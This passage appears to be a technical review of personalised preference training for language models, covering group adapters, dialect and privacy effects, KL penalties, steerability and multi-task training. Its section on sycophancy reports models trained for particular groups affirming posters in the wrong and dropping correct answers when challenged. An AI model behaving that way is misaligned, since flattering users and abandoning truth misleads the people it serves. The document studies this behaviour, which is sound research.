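The promise that nobody loses depends on identifying each user's group correctly. Suppose the model does this 90% of the time in the 80–20 example and then answers as if it were certain. Users in both groups get their preferred answer about 89% of the time. The minority gains a lot, since they almost never got their preferred answer under the pooled reward. Users as a whole also do better, but this isn't a Pareto improvement because the majority falls from 99.9% to 89%.

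The model can reduce the damage by adapting less when it is uncertain. Gârbacea recommends that it behave conservatively or ask the user. But as with cautious training, the users it has the least information about would then get responses closest to the shared default.

Kirk and colleagues warn that systems may sort people by demographic or geographic assumptions without their consent. Asking for explicit feedback avoids some of this guesswork but gives users more work, and people from marginalised communities may have to do the most unpaid correcting because the defaults fit them worst.

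### Privacy costs more for one person

Gârbacea points out that a system can infer a user's political views, health conditions or sexual orientation from a record of apparently harmless choices about style and content. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) adds that every use of a reward model leaks a little information about the comparisons used to train it.

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding randomness. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) applies it to preference labels. The released information can change an observer's belief about one preference by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The method treats prompts and answers as public, which may suit paid annotation but not someone's conversations with a personal assistant.

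Randomising labels harms a personal model more than a pooled one. Randomised response, a standard technique, flips each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), or 27% at ε = 1. A 60–40 preference then looks like a 55–45 one, and learning it equally well takes nearly five times as many comparisons. A company with a million labels still has enough data, but a user with 20 labels has too little.

Another option is to keep sensitive raw data on users' own devices during training, as in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026).

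### How far should a personal model move?

Kirk and colleagues argue for personalisation within bounds, because a model that adapts without limit could reinforce a user's biases or exploit a vulnerable person. A limit on KL divergence isn't enough, because it doesn't control the direction in which the model changes. Under a limit of 0.5 nats, a model that uses a casual tone half the time could come to use it 95% of the time. The same limit could allow the probability of a dangerous answer to rise from one in a thousand to about one in eight.

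Gârbacea instead limits personalisation by subject. Developers could personalise tone, length and technical level freely, but would need safeguards such as user control to personalise responses on value-laden topics. They would handle factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties the same way for everybody. In training, this would mean switching off the personal part of the reward for those last three subjects. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) suggests a softer version, in which penalty terms keep personal rewards within acceptable limits.

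Style and substance are hard to separate, though. Gârbacea treats a preference for confident assertions as legitimate, but a model that satisfies that preference by dropping the caveats from an uncertain medical answer makes the answer less accurate.

Experiments have had mixed results on how often personal information distorts factual answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) placed a matching user profile directly before a question and found that inappropriate agreement with the user rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalisation made no significant difference to how often most models accepted users' wrong answers to philosophy and law questions.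 The two papers used different tests, and both studied information in the prompt, so neither measured the effect of training a model separately for each person.

A shared model also influences the positions users take. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. The proposed remedy is to maximise each user's satisfaction while maintaining a minimum diversity of viewpoints, which would sometimes mean showing people answers they like less.

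Kirk and colleagues consider it an open question who sets the bounds, and they recommend a hierarchy of rules that depend on risk. Gârbacea wants a public process that people can challenge as they can laws. Users could inspect, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, but they couldn't opt out of the common rules on accuracy and safety.

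## Whether equal training gives equal benefit

If a developer trains a separate adapter for each group with the same amount of data and the same settings, the groups receive equal training but may not benefit equally. The same problem arises with a shared model, because any rule for dividing data or movement involves an assumption about how much each group gains from its share.

### Thirteen groups and one recipe

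Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. They adapted four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to 13 groups of Americans defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. The data came from Pew opinion surveys. A language model turned each survey question into a message someone might send to a chatbot, and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. In every preference pair, the preferred reply supported the group's most common answer and the rejected reply supported a different one.

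Within each category, every group had the same training questions and the same number of pairs. The adapters for Democrats and Republicans each trained on 28,170 pairs, and those for men and women on 13,500, so comparisons between categories aren't meaningful. The study left out questions on which all the groups in a category had the same most common answer.

Zhao and colleagues compared three methods. The first named the user's group in the prompt, the second used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate the preferred replies, and the third used DPO to train it on both preferred and rejected replies, with β at 0.1. Applying each method to four models and 13 groups produced 156 versions. A version matched its group on a new question if it assigned a higher per-token probability to the replies arguing for the group's most common answer than to the replies for any other answer.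 The table shows how often this happened on about 265 new questions, averaged over the four models.

| Group | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 40.5% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| Republican | 34.9% | 39.1% | 41.7% |
| Men | 40.8% | 41.6% | 43.6% |
| Women | 39.0% | 47.7% | 48.2% |
| High school or less | 39.1% | 43.9% | 45.5% |
| Some college | 41.2% | 44.1% | 48.4% |
| College degree | 40.1% | 46.1% | 47.8% |
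| Low income | 40.5% | 48.3% | 49.4% |
| Middle income | 40.6% | 44.6% | 47.4% |
| High income | 39.8% | 44.7% | 46.2% |
| Married or partnered | 40.0% | 44.3% | 44.9% |
| Previously married | 40.0% | 45.1% | 46.4% |
| Never married | 40.3% | 45.1% | 49.1% |

With DPO, every group improved on all four models, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened in every category. In the political category, it roughly doubled, from 5.6 to 11.7 points.

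Zhao and colleagues resampled the questions 1,000 times to see which differences might be due to the choice of questions. Democrats gained 6.1 points more than Republicans (95% interval 1.3 to 11.4), women gained 6.3 more than men (2.5 to 9.9), and people who had never married gained 3.6 more than married or partnered people (0.1 to 6.7). The intervals for differences by education and income all included zero.

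The result for marital status is fragile because its interval only just excludes zero and it was one of 11 comparisons. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because each adapter was trained only once. They cover the difference in gains, which isn't always the change in the size of the gap. For gender, men started 1.8 points ahead and women ended 4.6 points ahead, so the gap grew by less than the difference in gains.

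The adapters learned something specific to each group. On questions where two groups had different most common answers, DPO increased how often a model gave its own group's answer from 29.1% to 40.6%. Models trained for the other groups gave that answer 28.0% of the time, slightly less than before. If training had only taught the models to pick popular answers, both rates would have risen.

The size of the inequality also depended on the method, although women gained far more than men with both DPO and SFT. Democrats gained 12.9 points with DPO and Republicans 6.8, but with SFT, which used the same preferred replies, the gains were 5.5 and 4.3. Naming the group in the prompt helped Republicans more, with a gain of about three points compared with one for Democrats. So the political difference can't be a fixed property of the two groups' opinions, although these comparisons between methods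 were reported without uncertainty intervals.

### Sycophancy after group training

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Zhao and colleagues measured it in seven ways, using prompts that didn't state the user's group. In one test, the models replied to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, and another language model rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each reply affirmed the poster.

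After DPO, models trained for Democrats averaged 2.93 and those trained for Republicans 2.66. Compared with the original models, affirmation fell in all four Republican versions and rose in three of the four Democratic ones. By education, the averages were 2.72 for high school or less, 2.82 for some college and 2.84 for a college degree.

In another test, the models answered 1,000 factual questions and were then told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Models trained for Republicans switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 13.1% of questions, compared with 10.1% for models trained for Democrats. The rate was 13.2% for models trained for people with a high school education or less and 10.7% for models trained for people with a college degree.

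Models that improved more at matching a group's opinions were not consistently more or less likely to abandon correct answers. Among income groups, matching improved most for low-income people, and their models abandoned correct answers more often than those for high-income people (13.1% against 11.6%). Among marital-status groups, matching improved most for people who had never married, but their models abandoned correct answers least often, at 11.1%.

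The target group accounted for 44% of the variation in how affirmation changed, after allowing for differences between categories, against about 18% expected by chance. It also mattered for both measures of how models responded to being challenged. For the other four measures, including how indirectly the models gave their opinions, it explained no more than expected by chance. A single sycophancy score would hide much of this, because the changes often went in opposite directions. Nine of the 52 DPO versions looked almost unchanged on average, even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation.

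Some of these changes may be opinions carried over from the training data. One author had left work for hours to visit a grandmother in hospital, and later got into trouble over a long lunch break. A Democratic version sided with the author, while a Republican one defended workplace rules. The most similar training question asked whether people had cut their working hours to balance work and family, and the two groups' most common answers were opposite. The Democratic version may have learned a different view about work rather than learned to flatter.

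### Equal pairs, unknown movement

Zhao and colleagues used the same questions, number of pairs, β and other settings for each model, but they don't report how far each one moved from its reference model in KL divergence. The Democratic versions may have gained more because they moved further, or because they improved more per nat. Models trained with the same settings can move different distances, as Ziegler and colleagues' runs with different seeds showed.

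The scoring can create a third kind of difference. Suppose two groups each face a question with two possible answers, and the reference model gives the first group's preferred answer 45% of the time and the second group's 20%. Moving the model 0.1 nats towards each group's answer raises these figures to about 67% and 40%. The increases are similar, but only the first group's answer becomes the more likely one and counts as a match, so the scores would suggest full success for the first group and no progress for the second.

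Another way to score gains is to ask how much of the remaining gap training closes. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, use this measure after training models with DPO on 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values. If a score rises from a to a′, the gain is

$$\frac{a'-a}{1-a}$$

Based on the averages in the table, DPO closed 22% of the gap for Democrats but 10% for Republicans, and 15% for women but 5% for men. The inequality therefore remains after accounting for how much room each group had to improve.

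### Equal numbers of ratings from different people

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness.

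People's ratings of the answers differed systematically by group. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1 and its emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

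| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant, so equal numbers of ratings produced different models. But the differences don't show that conservatives, Black people or men benefited less. A single AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored every model by the same standard, even though the raters' own standards differed. A model trained on conservatives' ratings might suit conservatives well and still get a lower score. Testing this would require each group to rate the model trained on its own feedback.

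How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement between raters made a bigger difference than which group they chose. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when the researchers trained on every individual rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings of each answer, 0.158 when they took the majority's rating, 0.146 when they kept one rater at random, and 0.039 when they kept just the answers everyone agreed on.

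Keeping every rating provides more data, since each answer had about three raters, but this can't fully explain its advantage over majority vote. Averaging also leaves only one label per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. An average preserves some of the strength of a minority's objection, which a majority vote discards. Two groups could therefore supply equal numbers of ratings and still have unequal influence if one group's members disagree more among themselves and the developer settles disagreements by majority vote.

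### Dialects, languages and countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) had already looked for unequal benefits in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, which compared nine open models from different stages of training. In one test, the models read transcripts of a word-guessing game played by American, Indian or Nigerian English speakers and had to guess the secret word. Before any chat training, accuracy was about 5% to 8% for all three dialects. Afterwards, the gap between dialects was as large as 17.1 percentage points.

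Preference training contributed little to the unequal accuracy gains among English speakers from different countries. Fine-tuning Mistral on example conversations raised its accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. The later preference training made much smaller changes, though one of them significantly improved accuracy for American English.

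The results for other languages were better. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and didn't fall significantly in any. Results were mixed on a second test, which asked models to find answers in a passage, and every chat model got worse in Bengali. Ryan and colleagues traced the improvements to fine-tuning data that developers had thought of as English. About 13% of one large dataset was in other languages, but only 71 examples were in Bengali.

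They also compared the models' opinions with survey answers from seven countries. Before chat training, Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans. Afterwards, it agreed with Americans 3.5 points more. The other models shifted in the same direction.

The models came from different developers, and the groups had very different amounts of data, so these comparisons can't show what equal training would do. Later work has not always found the same shift in opinions. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) tested OLMo-2-7B, an open model, at each stage of training and found that its answers matched the World Values Survey better after post-training. The paper suggests that the fine-tuning data may have been closer to the survey respondents' views.

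The dialect gap persists in recent models. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave models including GPT-5.5 the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American English (AAE), and every model family did worse on the AAE versions. Splitting the text into single characters, so that both dialects were divided the same way, widened the gap in five of nine models and narrowed it in four.

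Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, came closer to measuring what training does for each group. They followed ten series of open models with every training stage publicly available. For each request, they prepared two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety of English and one in Standard English, and measured how much each stage changed the log-probability of each reply, in nats per token. If training raised the log-probability of the reply in a given variety more for a user of that variety than for someone who wrote in Standard English, it favoured adapting to that user.

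In all ten series, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, although the finished models appeared to treat users equally by giving nearly everyone Standard English. The average difference was 0.020 nats per token, or 2 nats over a 100-token reply, which is roughly a sevenfold difference in relative probability.

These figures account for how probable each reply was before DPO. In one 32-billion-parameter model, this adjustment changed the difference from −0.031 to +0.012. The measure covers only two chosen replies, so it isn't the KL divergence over everything the model might write.

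Kou and colleagues also added pairs that rewarded a small OLMo model for answering AAE and Singlish users in their own variety. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on dialect features that the pairs didn't cover. Adding 60,000, a third of all the pairs, increased the model's use of those features, but the model then also used some dialect with people who had written in Standard English. Fewer than 1% of the prompts in the original preference data contained recognisable dialect, so some groups may need far more than a proportional share of the data before the model responds to them differently.

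### Why the gains differ

A group could gain less than others from the same amount of training because the model starts further from what its members want, because they disagree with each other, because their data are worse, or because the test understates their gains. None of the experiments on groups distinguishes between these explanations.

There is good evidence that a model's starting point can change the effect of training. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) ran DPO with the same data on an unchanged model and on one that had first learned to imitate human responses. DPO moved the unchanged model's answers closer to human ones in three of four settings, but moved the imitation-trained model's answers further away in all four.

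The starting match in the survey experiment explains much less. Democrats began ahead of Republicans and gained more, while men began ahead of women and gained less. The three marital groups began within half a point of one another but gained between 4.9 and 8.8 points. But the match depends only on the model's top-ranked answer, so it could miss large differences in the probabilities of the other answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that earlier post-training had already pushed the models towards left-leaning opinions, which would make further movement in that direction easier.

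Disagreement within a group may reduce how much the group benefits from training, because contradictory labels weaken the training signal. The survey experiment had no contradictory labels, since the preferred reply always argued for the group's most common answer. An answer chosen by 40% of a group produced the same kind of pair as one chosen by 95%. Disagreement could still have made the answers to new questions harder to predict. In the ratings experiment, women agreed with one another about toxicity as much as men did (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet women's feedback and men's feedback produced models with different toxicity scores. Disagreement probably matters more in ordinary preference data, where the contradictions stay in the labels.

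Poor data are a more convincing explanation for dialects than for survey opinions. Elle found that the same problem written in AAE and in Standard English produced gradients that differed more than those from two unrelated Standard English texts. What a model learns from Standard English may therefore carry over poorly to AAE, although a different gradient isn't necessarily a weaker one. More dialect data may not change a model's bias against AAE speakers, however. *Aligning to What?* (2025) measured covert bias against AAE after several kinds of preference training, including training on data translated into AAE, and most of Mistral's bias scores didn't change significantly.

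Reward models can also give some groups a worse signal. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines their bias against AAE. Elle (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models reflect the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, even when the prompt steers them towards the group.

However, not every bias in a reward model affects training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that one reward model gave identical responses higher scores when the prompt contained a white or male attribute. Under GRPO, an increase shared by every answer to a prompt cancels out. The paper points instead to the reward model's preference for responses tailored to the demographic attribute in the prompt, which does affect training because it changes which answer scores highest.

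Better tests might shrink some of the gaps or reveal others. In the survey experiment, one point of match represents fewer than three questions, and an answer that rises from fourth place to second adds nothing to the score. Nobody asked Democrats or Republicans whether they preferred the models trained for them.

### Matching the movement

Equal training may benefit groups unequally because their adapters move different distances from the reference model, or because moving the same distance helps some groups more than others. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train each group's adapter as before, save checkpoints during training, and measure each checkpoint's KL divergence from the reference model on the same new questions. They would then compare groups at the same KL divergence, such as 0.1 or 0.2 nats, instead of after the same number of updates.

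If Democrats and Republicans gained equally at equal KL, the original difference would have arisen because one group's model moved further than the other's. Training longer or lowering β for the group whose model moved less might then close the gap. If Democrats still gained more at equal KL, Republicans would gain less per nat by this test, and an equal gain would require moving their model further, with a greater risk of side effects. Personalized GRPO and other methods that even out the training signal would help in the first case but might not be enough in the second.

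The KL over whole replies also includes changes in tone and length unrelated to opinions. A second measure could cover only the survey answers. Zhao and colleagues already calculate a probability for each answer to score the match, so comparing these probabilities before and after training would give a rough estimate without new training runs.

Matching the KL across groups wouldn't show why one group benefits less per nat. To test whether the starting point matters, researchers could compare groups on questions where the reference model gives their preferred answers the same probability. To test whether disagreement within a group matters, they could compare questions on which the group is nearly unanimous with ones on which it is split, then repeat the training with the minority's answers left in the labels. Having a different model, or people, write the replies would test whether the original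 writer argued better for some opinions than for others.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest randomly dividing survey respondents into artificial groups. Two random halves of a large sample should have nearly the same preferences, so any difference in their gains would mostly reflect chance. With several training runs per group, this would show how large a gap between real groups has to be before it needs an explanation other than chance.

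## Whether movement can be confined to one group or task

Letting a model move further for one group is a precise remedy only if the extra movement doesn't affect other groups. A separate adapter for that group prevents this, but in a shared model every update changes parameters that the model also uses for everyone else.

### Interference between two tasks

Suppose a model answers coding questions and messages from people seeking comfort. Each prompt has a short and a long answer, which the reference model gives equally often. Coders prefer the short answer by 1 point of reward, people seeking comfort prefer the long one by 0.5, and β is 0.5 for both. If the model could adjust its behaviour on each task separately, coders would get a short answer 88% of the time and people seeking comfort would get a long one 73% of the time.

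Suppose a single parameter θ controls brevity everywhere. The log-odds of a short answer are θ on coding questions and θ/2 on comfort messages. A task's gradient measures how quickly its objective improves as θ rises. At the start it is 0.25 for coding and −0.06 for comfort, so any step that helps one task hurts the other, a conflict researchers call gradient interference.

A real model has billions of parameters, so each task's gradient is a long vector, written g₁ for one task and g₂ for the other. A small step of size s along g₁ changes the other task's objective by about

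$$s\; g_1 \cdot g_2$$

A negative dot product means interference, and a positive one means that training on one task helps the other. Spillover can therefore be welcome.

The table shows where the brevity example settles, with coding listed first in each pair of values.

| | β | Short answers for coders | Long answers for comfort | Movement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate behaviour | 0.5, 0.5 | 88% | 73% | 0.33, 0.11 |
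| Separate behaviour | 0.25, 0.5 | 98% | 73% | 0.60, 0.11 |
| Shared θ | 0.5, 0.5 | 74% | 37% | 0.12, 0.03 |
| Shared θ | 0.25, 0.5 | 81% | 32% | 0.21, 0.06 |

With a shared θ, halving β for coding nearly doubles the movement on comfort messages, in the direction those users dislike. They lose a third as much reward as the coders gain. The argument for a common β assumes that each slice's reward depends only on how many nats the policy moves on that slice, which is false here. A penalty on the comfort messages alone can't give those users long answers more than half the time, because it can only pull θ back towards zero, where long and short answers are equally likely.

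One shared parameter is an extreme case. A second parameter that responded to the subject would let the model give coders short answers and everyone else longer ones, and it would learn to do so with enough training on both tasks. Interference would then slow training without changing the final result.

Real training often stops early, though, and the KL penalty does little to prevent spillover. Its gradient is zero at the reference model, so it doesn't oppose the first updates away from that model. It is also computed only on the training prompts, which may be why Chai's models became less safe despite a controller on the average KL. Spillover can also occur between groups, as when Kou and colleagues' dialect training affected users of Standard English.

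### Training towards one viewpoint

Many forms of personalisation rely on a shared model following the instructions in its prompt. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether a model trained towards one viewpoint can still adopt the opposite one on request.

The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions, such as deferring to a team leader or defending your own view, that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural values. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, for 12 runs per model. They trained on 1,417 questions and kept the rest for testing, including every question about work or family.

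A model was "steerable" on a question if it chose the matching action both when told to follow one end of the value and when told to follow the other. In a separate test, the model only had to recognise which action matched each end. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1 on the test questions.

| | Trained side chosen by default | Steerable | Both sides recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
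| After supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After a repair, described below | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Steerability had dropped to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. It was about 1% on work and family questions too, so the effect extended to topics that were absent from training.

The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, the original model scored 6.28 for following instructions to lean towards the side that training would oppose. The trained model scored 5.12, so it still leaned the way the user asked, though less strongly. Multiple-choice scores alone would greatly exaggerate the loss.

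### Did the penalty protect the other viewpoint?

Supervised fine-tuning has no KL penalty, so those results show what happens without one. Dierking and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO at several penalty strengths (given here as the reciprocals of their β values). With a penalty of 0.05, steerability fell below 25%. With a penalty of 2, it stayed above 80%, yet the model chose the trained side by default almost every time. A strong penalty let the developer change the default while keeping most of the model's ability to serve people who wanted something else.

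The results were less encouraging for RLHF on Llama, where steerability in free-text answers fell with longer training at every penalty strength. Some of the strongest penalties ended with the worst scores. Final steerability was 4.31 with a penalty of 0.1, compared with 5.38 with a penalty of 0.001.

This may be because the researchers computed the KL penalty from only the relative probabilities of the two listed actions, so it put no direct limit on the rest of the model's output. At a penalty of 0.1, the total probability of the two answer letters fell to 0.13, from more than 0.9 in the original model. This also makes the multiple-choice results for RLHF hard to trust, since they compare two answers that the model had mostly stopped giving.

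Each configuration had only one training run, and the training was deliberately one-sided, whereas ordinary preference data mix many aims and opinions. But some dissent in the labels did little to reduce movement toward the trained side. With a quarter of the labels reversed and the weakest penalty, the RLHF models chose the trained side 93% of the time, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous.

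### Two repairs

The repair in the table was a short round of fine-tuning on the recognition task, in which the model learned to say which action matched each viewpoint. The training included no instructions to adopt a viewpoint, yet steerability returned to 95% and the model kept most of its trained default. Free-text steerability also rose above its original level.

The repair had side effects. About 13% of the free-text answers were invalid, and one of the 12 models gave invalid answers 79% of the time. In another model, the trained default largely disappeared. The recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, so some of the improvement may be transfer between similar tasks.

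Dierking and colleagues suggest that models stop following a viewpoint mainly because they no longer recognise it. But when they trained Llama on the majority survey opinions of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, steerability fell from 46% to 31% even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition tuning still raised both to about 65%, so it may be a useful fix even if their explanation is incomplete.

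The other repair changes the training objective. A developer chooses a target distribution q over viewpoints, such as half for each side, and adds a penalty for departing from it. If p(s) is how often the model expresses viewpoint s, the new penalty is λ KL(p‖q), and the ideal solution satisfies

$$p(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{\beta+\lambda}$$

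where p_RLHF is the distribution that ordinary training would produce. Suppose ordinary training gives one viewpoint 99% of the time and the target is an even split. Setting λ equal to β brings the figure down to 91%, and setting λ to three times β brings it down to 76%. Within each viewpoint, the relative probabilities of the answers stay as ordinary RLHF would leave them, so the model can still learn to write better answers.

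In two preliminary experiments, this method moved a model towards one end of a rewarded value while bringing its answers on a different value closer to the target mix. This is close to what a developer needs to confine movement. But the method controls how often the model expresses each viewpoint unprompted, and the experiments didn't test whether it preserves steerability.

### Abilities lost in preference training

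Preference training can make a model worse at tasks such as mathematics, an effect developers call the alignment tax. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, measured it on TÜLU 2 13B, an open chat model. The table shows some of the model's scores after DPO with β set to 0.01.

| Preference data | Instruction following | Coding | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.2 | 45.1 | 91.8 |
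| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 50.7 | 37.7 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 52.8 | 45.9 | 91.9 |

Both datasets improved instruction following, but only Chatbot Arena, which contains volunteers' votes between chatbots, severely damaged safety. So the same β can lead to very different amounts of damage. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. If so, the model learned at least some of the damaging behavior directly from the data, not through spillover.

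With PPO, the best β depended on the reward model. Ivison and colleagues chose 0.05 for a reward model with 13 billion parameters and 0.0325 for one with 70 billion. Lowering β further hurt overall performance badly with the smaller reward model but less with the larger one, presumably because the larger one was harder to exploit.

The best β also depended on the test. The lowest value gave the highest score on AlpacaEval 2 but reduced accuracy on grade-school maths. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2, and the reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so some of that gain may reflect what GPT-4 in particular prefers. The best length of training also varied by test. AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising for three passes through the prompts, while maths scores peaked after one pass and scores on a test of precise instruction-following peaked after half a pass.

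Setting a low β on chat prompts and a high one on maths would work only if the maths losses came from movement on the maths prompts in the training data. If they came from updates on chat prompts, a higher β for maths would counteract the damage without removing its cause. The experimental runs each used a single β throughout, so they can't show which prompts caused the losses.

They also don't show how well KL predicts forgetting. A low β tends to allow more movement and came with more losses, but testing the prediction requires comparing the KL on a particular set of prompts with the ability lost on those prompts. Two runs could have the same average KL on chat prompts but very different effects on the model's maths ability. The RLHF results on viewpoints give another reason for caution, because a strong penalty on two listed answers did little to protect the model's other behaviour.

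### Training in Norwegian

The choice of training text also affects what a model loses, particularly in languages with little data. Developers often train the model to imitate conversations translated from English, which can teach it stilted phrasing. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in Norwegian Bokmål.

The experiment started with an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on a lot of Norwegian text. A short round of training on 1,000 English conversations taught it to respond to requests. The model then wrote its own Norwegian answers to translated prompts, and a language model with much poorer Norwegian graded their general quality, without explicitly rewarding fluency.

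In 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half, five native speakers found this model's answers more fluent than those of a model that had imitated translated answers. It also beat the model that had graded it in 92% of comparisons. Across eight graders, the grader's fluency was almost unrelated to the fluency of the model it trained.

Training on the model's own answers mostly changes how often it gives answers it could already write, so it is more likely to keep qualities the reward doesn't measure, such as natural phrasing. Training it to imitate translations makes it produce text it would rarely have written, which changes it in unwanted ways even when the translated answers are helpful.

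Samuel and colleagues saw some spillover from the English stage, which made the model more likely to answer Norwegian prompts in English and lowered its automatic fluency score to 87.5%. The score recovered to about 93% within 50 updates of Norwegian training. The final score was 94.2% after one pass through the English data, 92.8% after four passes, and 91.0% with a translated version of the data. The method requires a model that already writes the language well, which many languages lack.

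### How developers train one model on many tasks

Developers often deal with conflicts between tasks by training on them in stages. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2025) describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained with two stages of GRPO. Each domain had its own data, reward system and method of choosing prompts.

The reasoning stage used 300,000 examples of code, mathematics, logic and science. Tencent kept the KL penalty fairly small in this stage to encourage exploration, because the model was already good at these tasks and its answers varied little. The general stage used 160,000 instructions covering a dozen areas, including translation, creative writing and safety. Tencent raised the penalty for this stage to prevent forgetting and sudden collapses in performance. It also kept 10% reasoning data in the mix.

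*Hunyuan-TurboS* documents a developer setting β differently for different kinds of task, but gives no values. The penalty varied by stage, and within the general stage, creative writing and medical questions apparently shared one setting. The report also doesn't separate the effect of the higher penalty from that of the retained reasoning data. A higher β protects newly learned reasoning only if the reference model comes from the end of the reasoning stage. If the reference came from before that stage, the penalty would pull the model back toward how it behaved before it learned that reasoning.

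Other developers drop the KL term for reasoning, as in Lambert's examples of GLM-5 and Kimi. A less drastic option is to lower the penalty at particular points in an answer. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, tried this with a small GPT-2 model that had been trained to add numbers of up to seven digits and was then trained further on eight-digit numbers. Most of the steps were the same as before, but the model failed at a few "critical tokens", where it tended to treat the number as if it were shorter.

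They multiplied the KL penalty at each token by

$$\left(1 - \frac{H}{H_{\max}}\right)^k$$

where H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction, H_max is the highest possible entropy, and k sets how strongly the penalty responds. For the seven-digit model, the term in brackets averaged 0.13 lower at critical tokens than elsewhere. If it is close to 1 elsewhere and k is 10, critical tokens get about a quarter of the usual penalty.

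Vassoyan and colleagues relax the penalty for departing from the reference model where that model is uncertain, but keep it in force for most of each answer. Their model learned eight-digit addition much better this way than with the standard penalty, with which it often slipped back to its original predictions at the critical tokens. Banerjee and colleagues instead tighten the penalty where the reward is uncertain. Relaxing the penalty is safer for addition problems because a program can check the answer. When the reward comes from a few people's preferences, both the reference model and the reward may be unreliable on the same prompts.

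### More samples instead of a lower penalty

Lowering the penalty doesn't help on prompts where every sampled answer fails, because GRPO then gets no signal from the reward. Developers can address this by sampling more answers for some prompts. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of how many answers to sample for each prompt as a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. The capacity is the total number of answers the model can write in each round of training.

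If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the value of sampling N answers to it is

$$\text{Value}(N,p) = \big(1-p^N-(1-p)^N\big)\; p\,(1-p)^2$$

The part in brackets is the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer, which GRPO needs. The rest approximates how much an update would raise the success rate. An update on a correct answer raises the log-odds of success roughly in proportion to 1 − p, and each unit of log-odds raises p by about p(1 − p). The product of these two factors is largest when p is one third.

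Suppose three prompts have success rates of 90%, 50% and 10%, and the model can write 24 answers in total, with at least two for each prompt. An equal split gives each prompt eight. The knapsack rule gives them 2, 7 and 15, because it weights a useful signal from the hardest prompt nine times as heavily as one from the easiest. This raises the chance of a useful signal from the hardest prompt from 57% to 79% and lowers the chance for the easiest from 57% to 18%.

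Li and colleagues estimate p from the previous pass through the data. Prompts that the model has never solved have an estimated p of zero, so they get the samples left over after the other prompts have received enough. A single prompt could receive up to 93 samples.

On maths problems, the rule increased the share of samples that contributed to learning by about 20% to 40%. For three of the models tested, average scores were 1.9 to 3.8 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Li and colleagues report a gain of 2.7 for a fourth, but its scores on the individual tests suggest a gain of about 0.6. They estimate that ordinary GRPO would need about twice as much computation to match the method.

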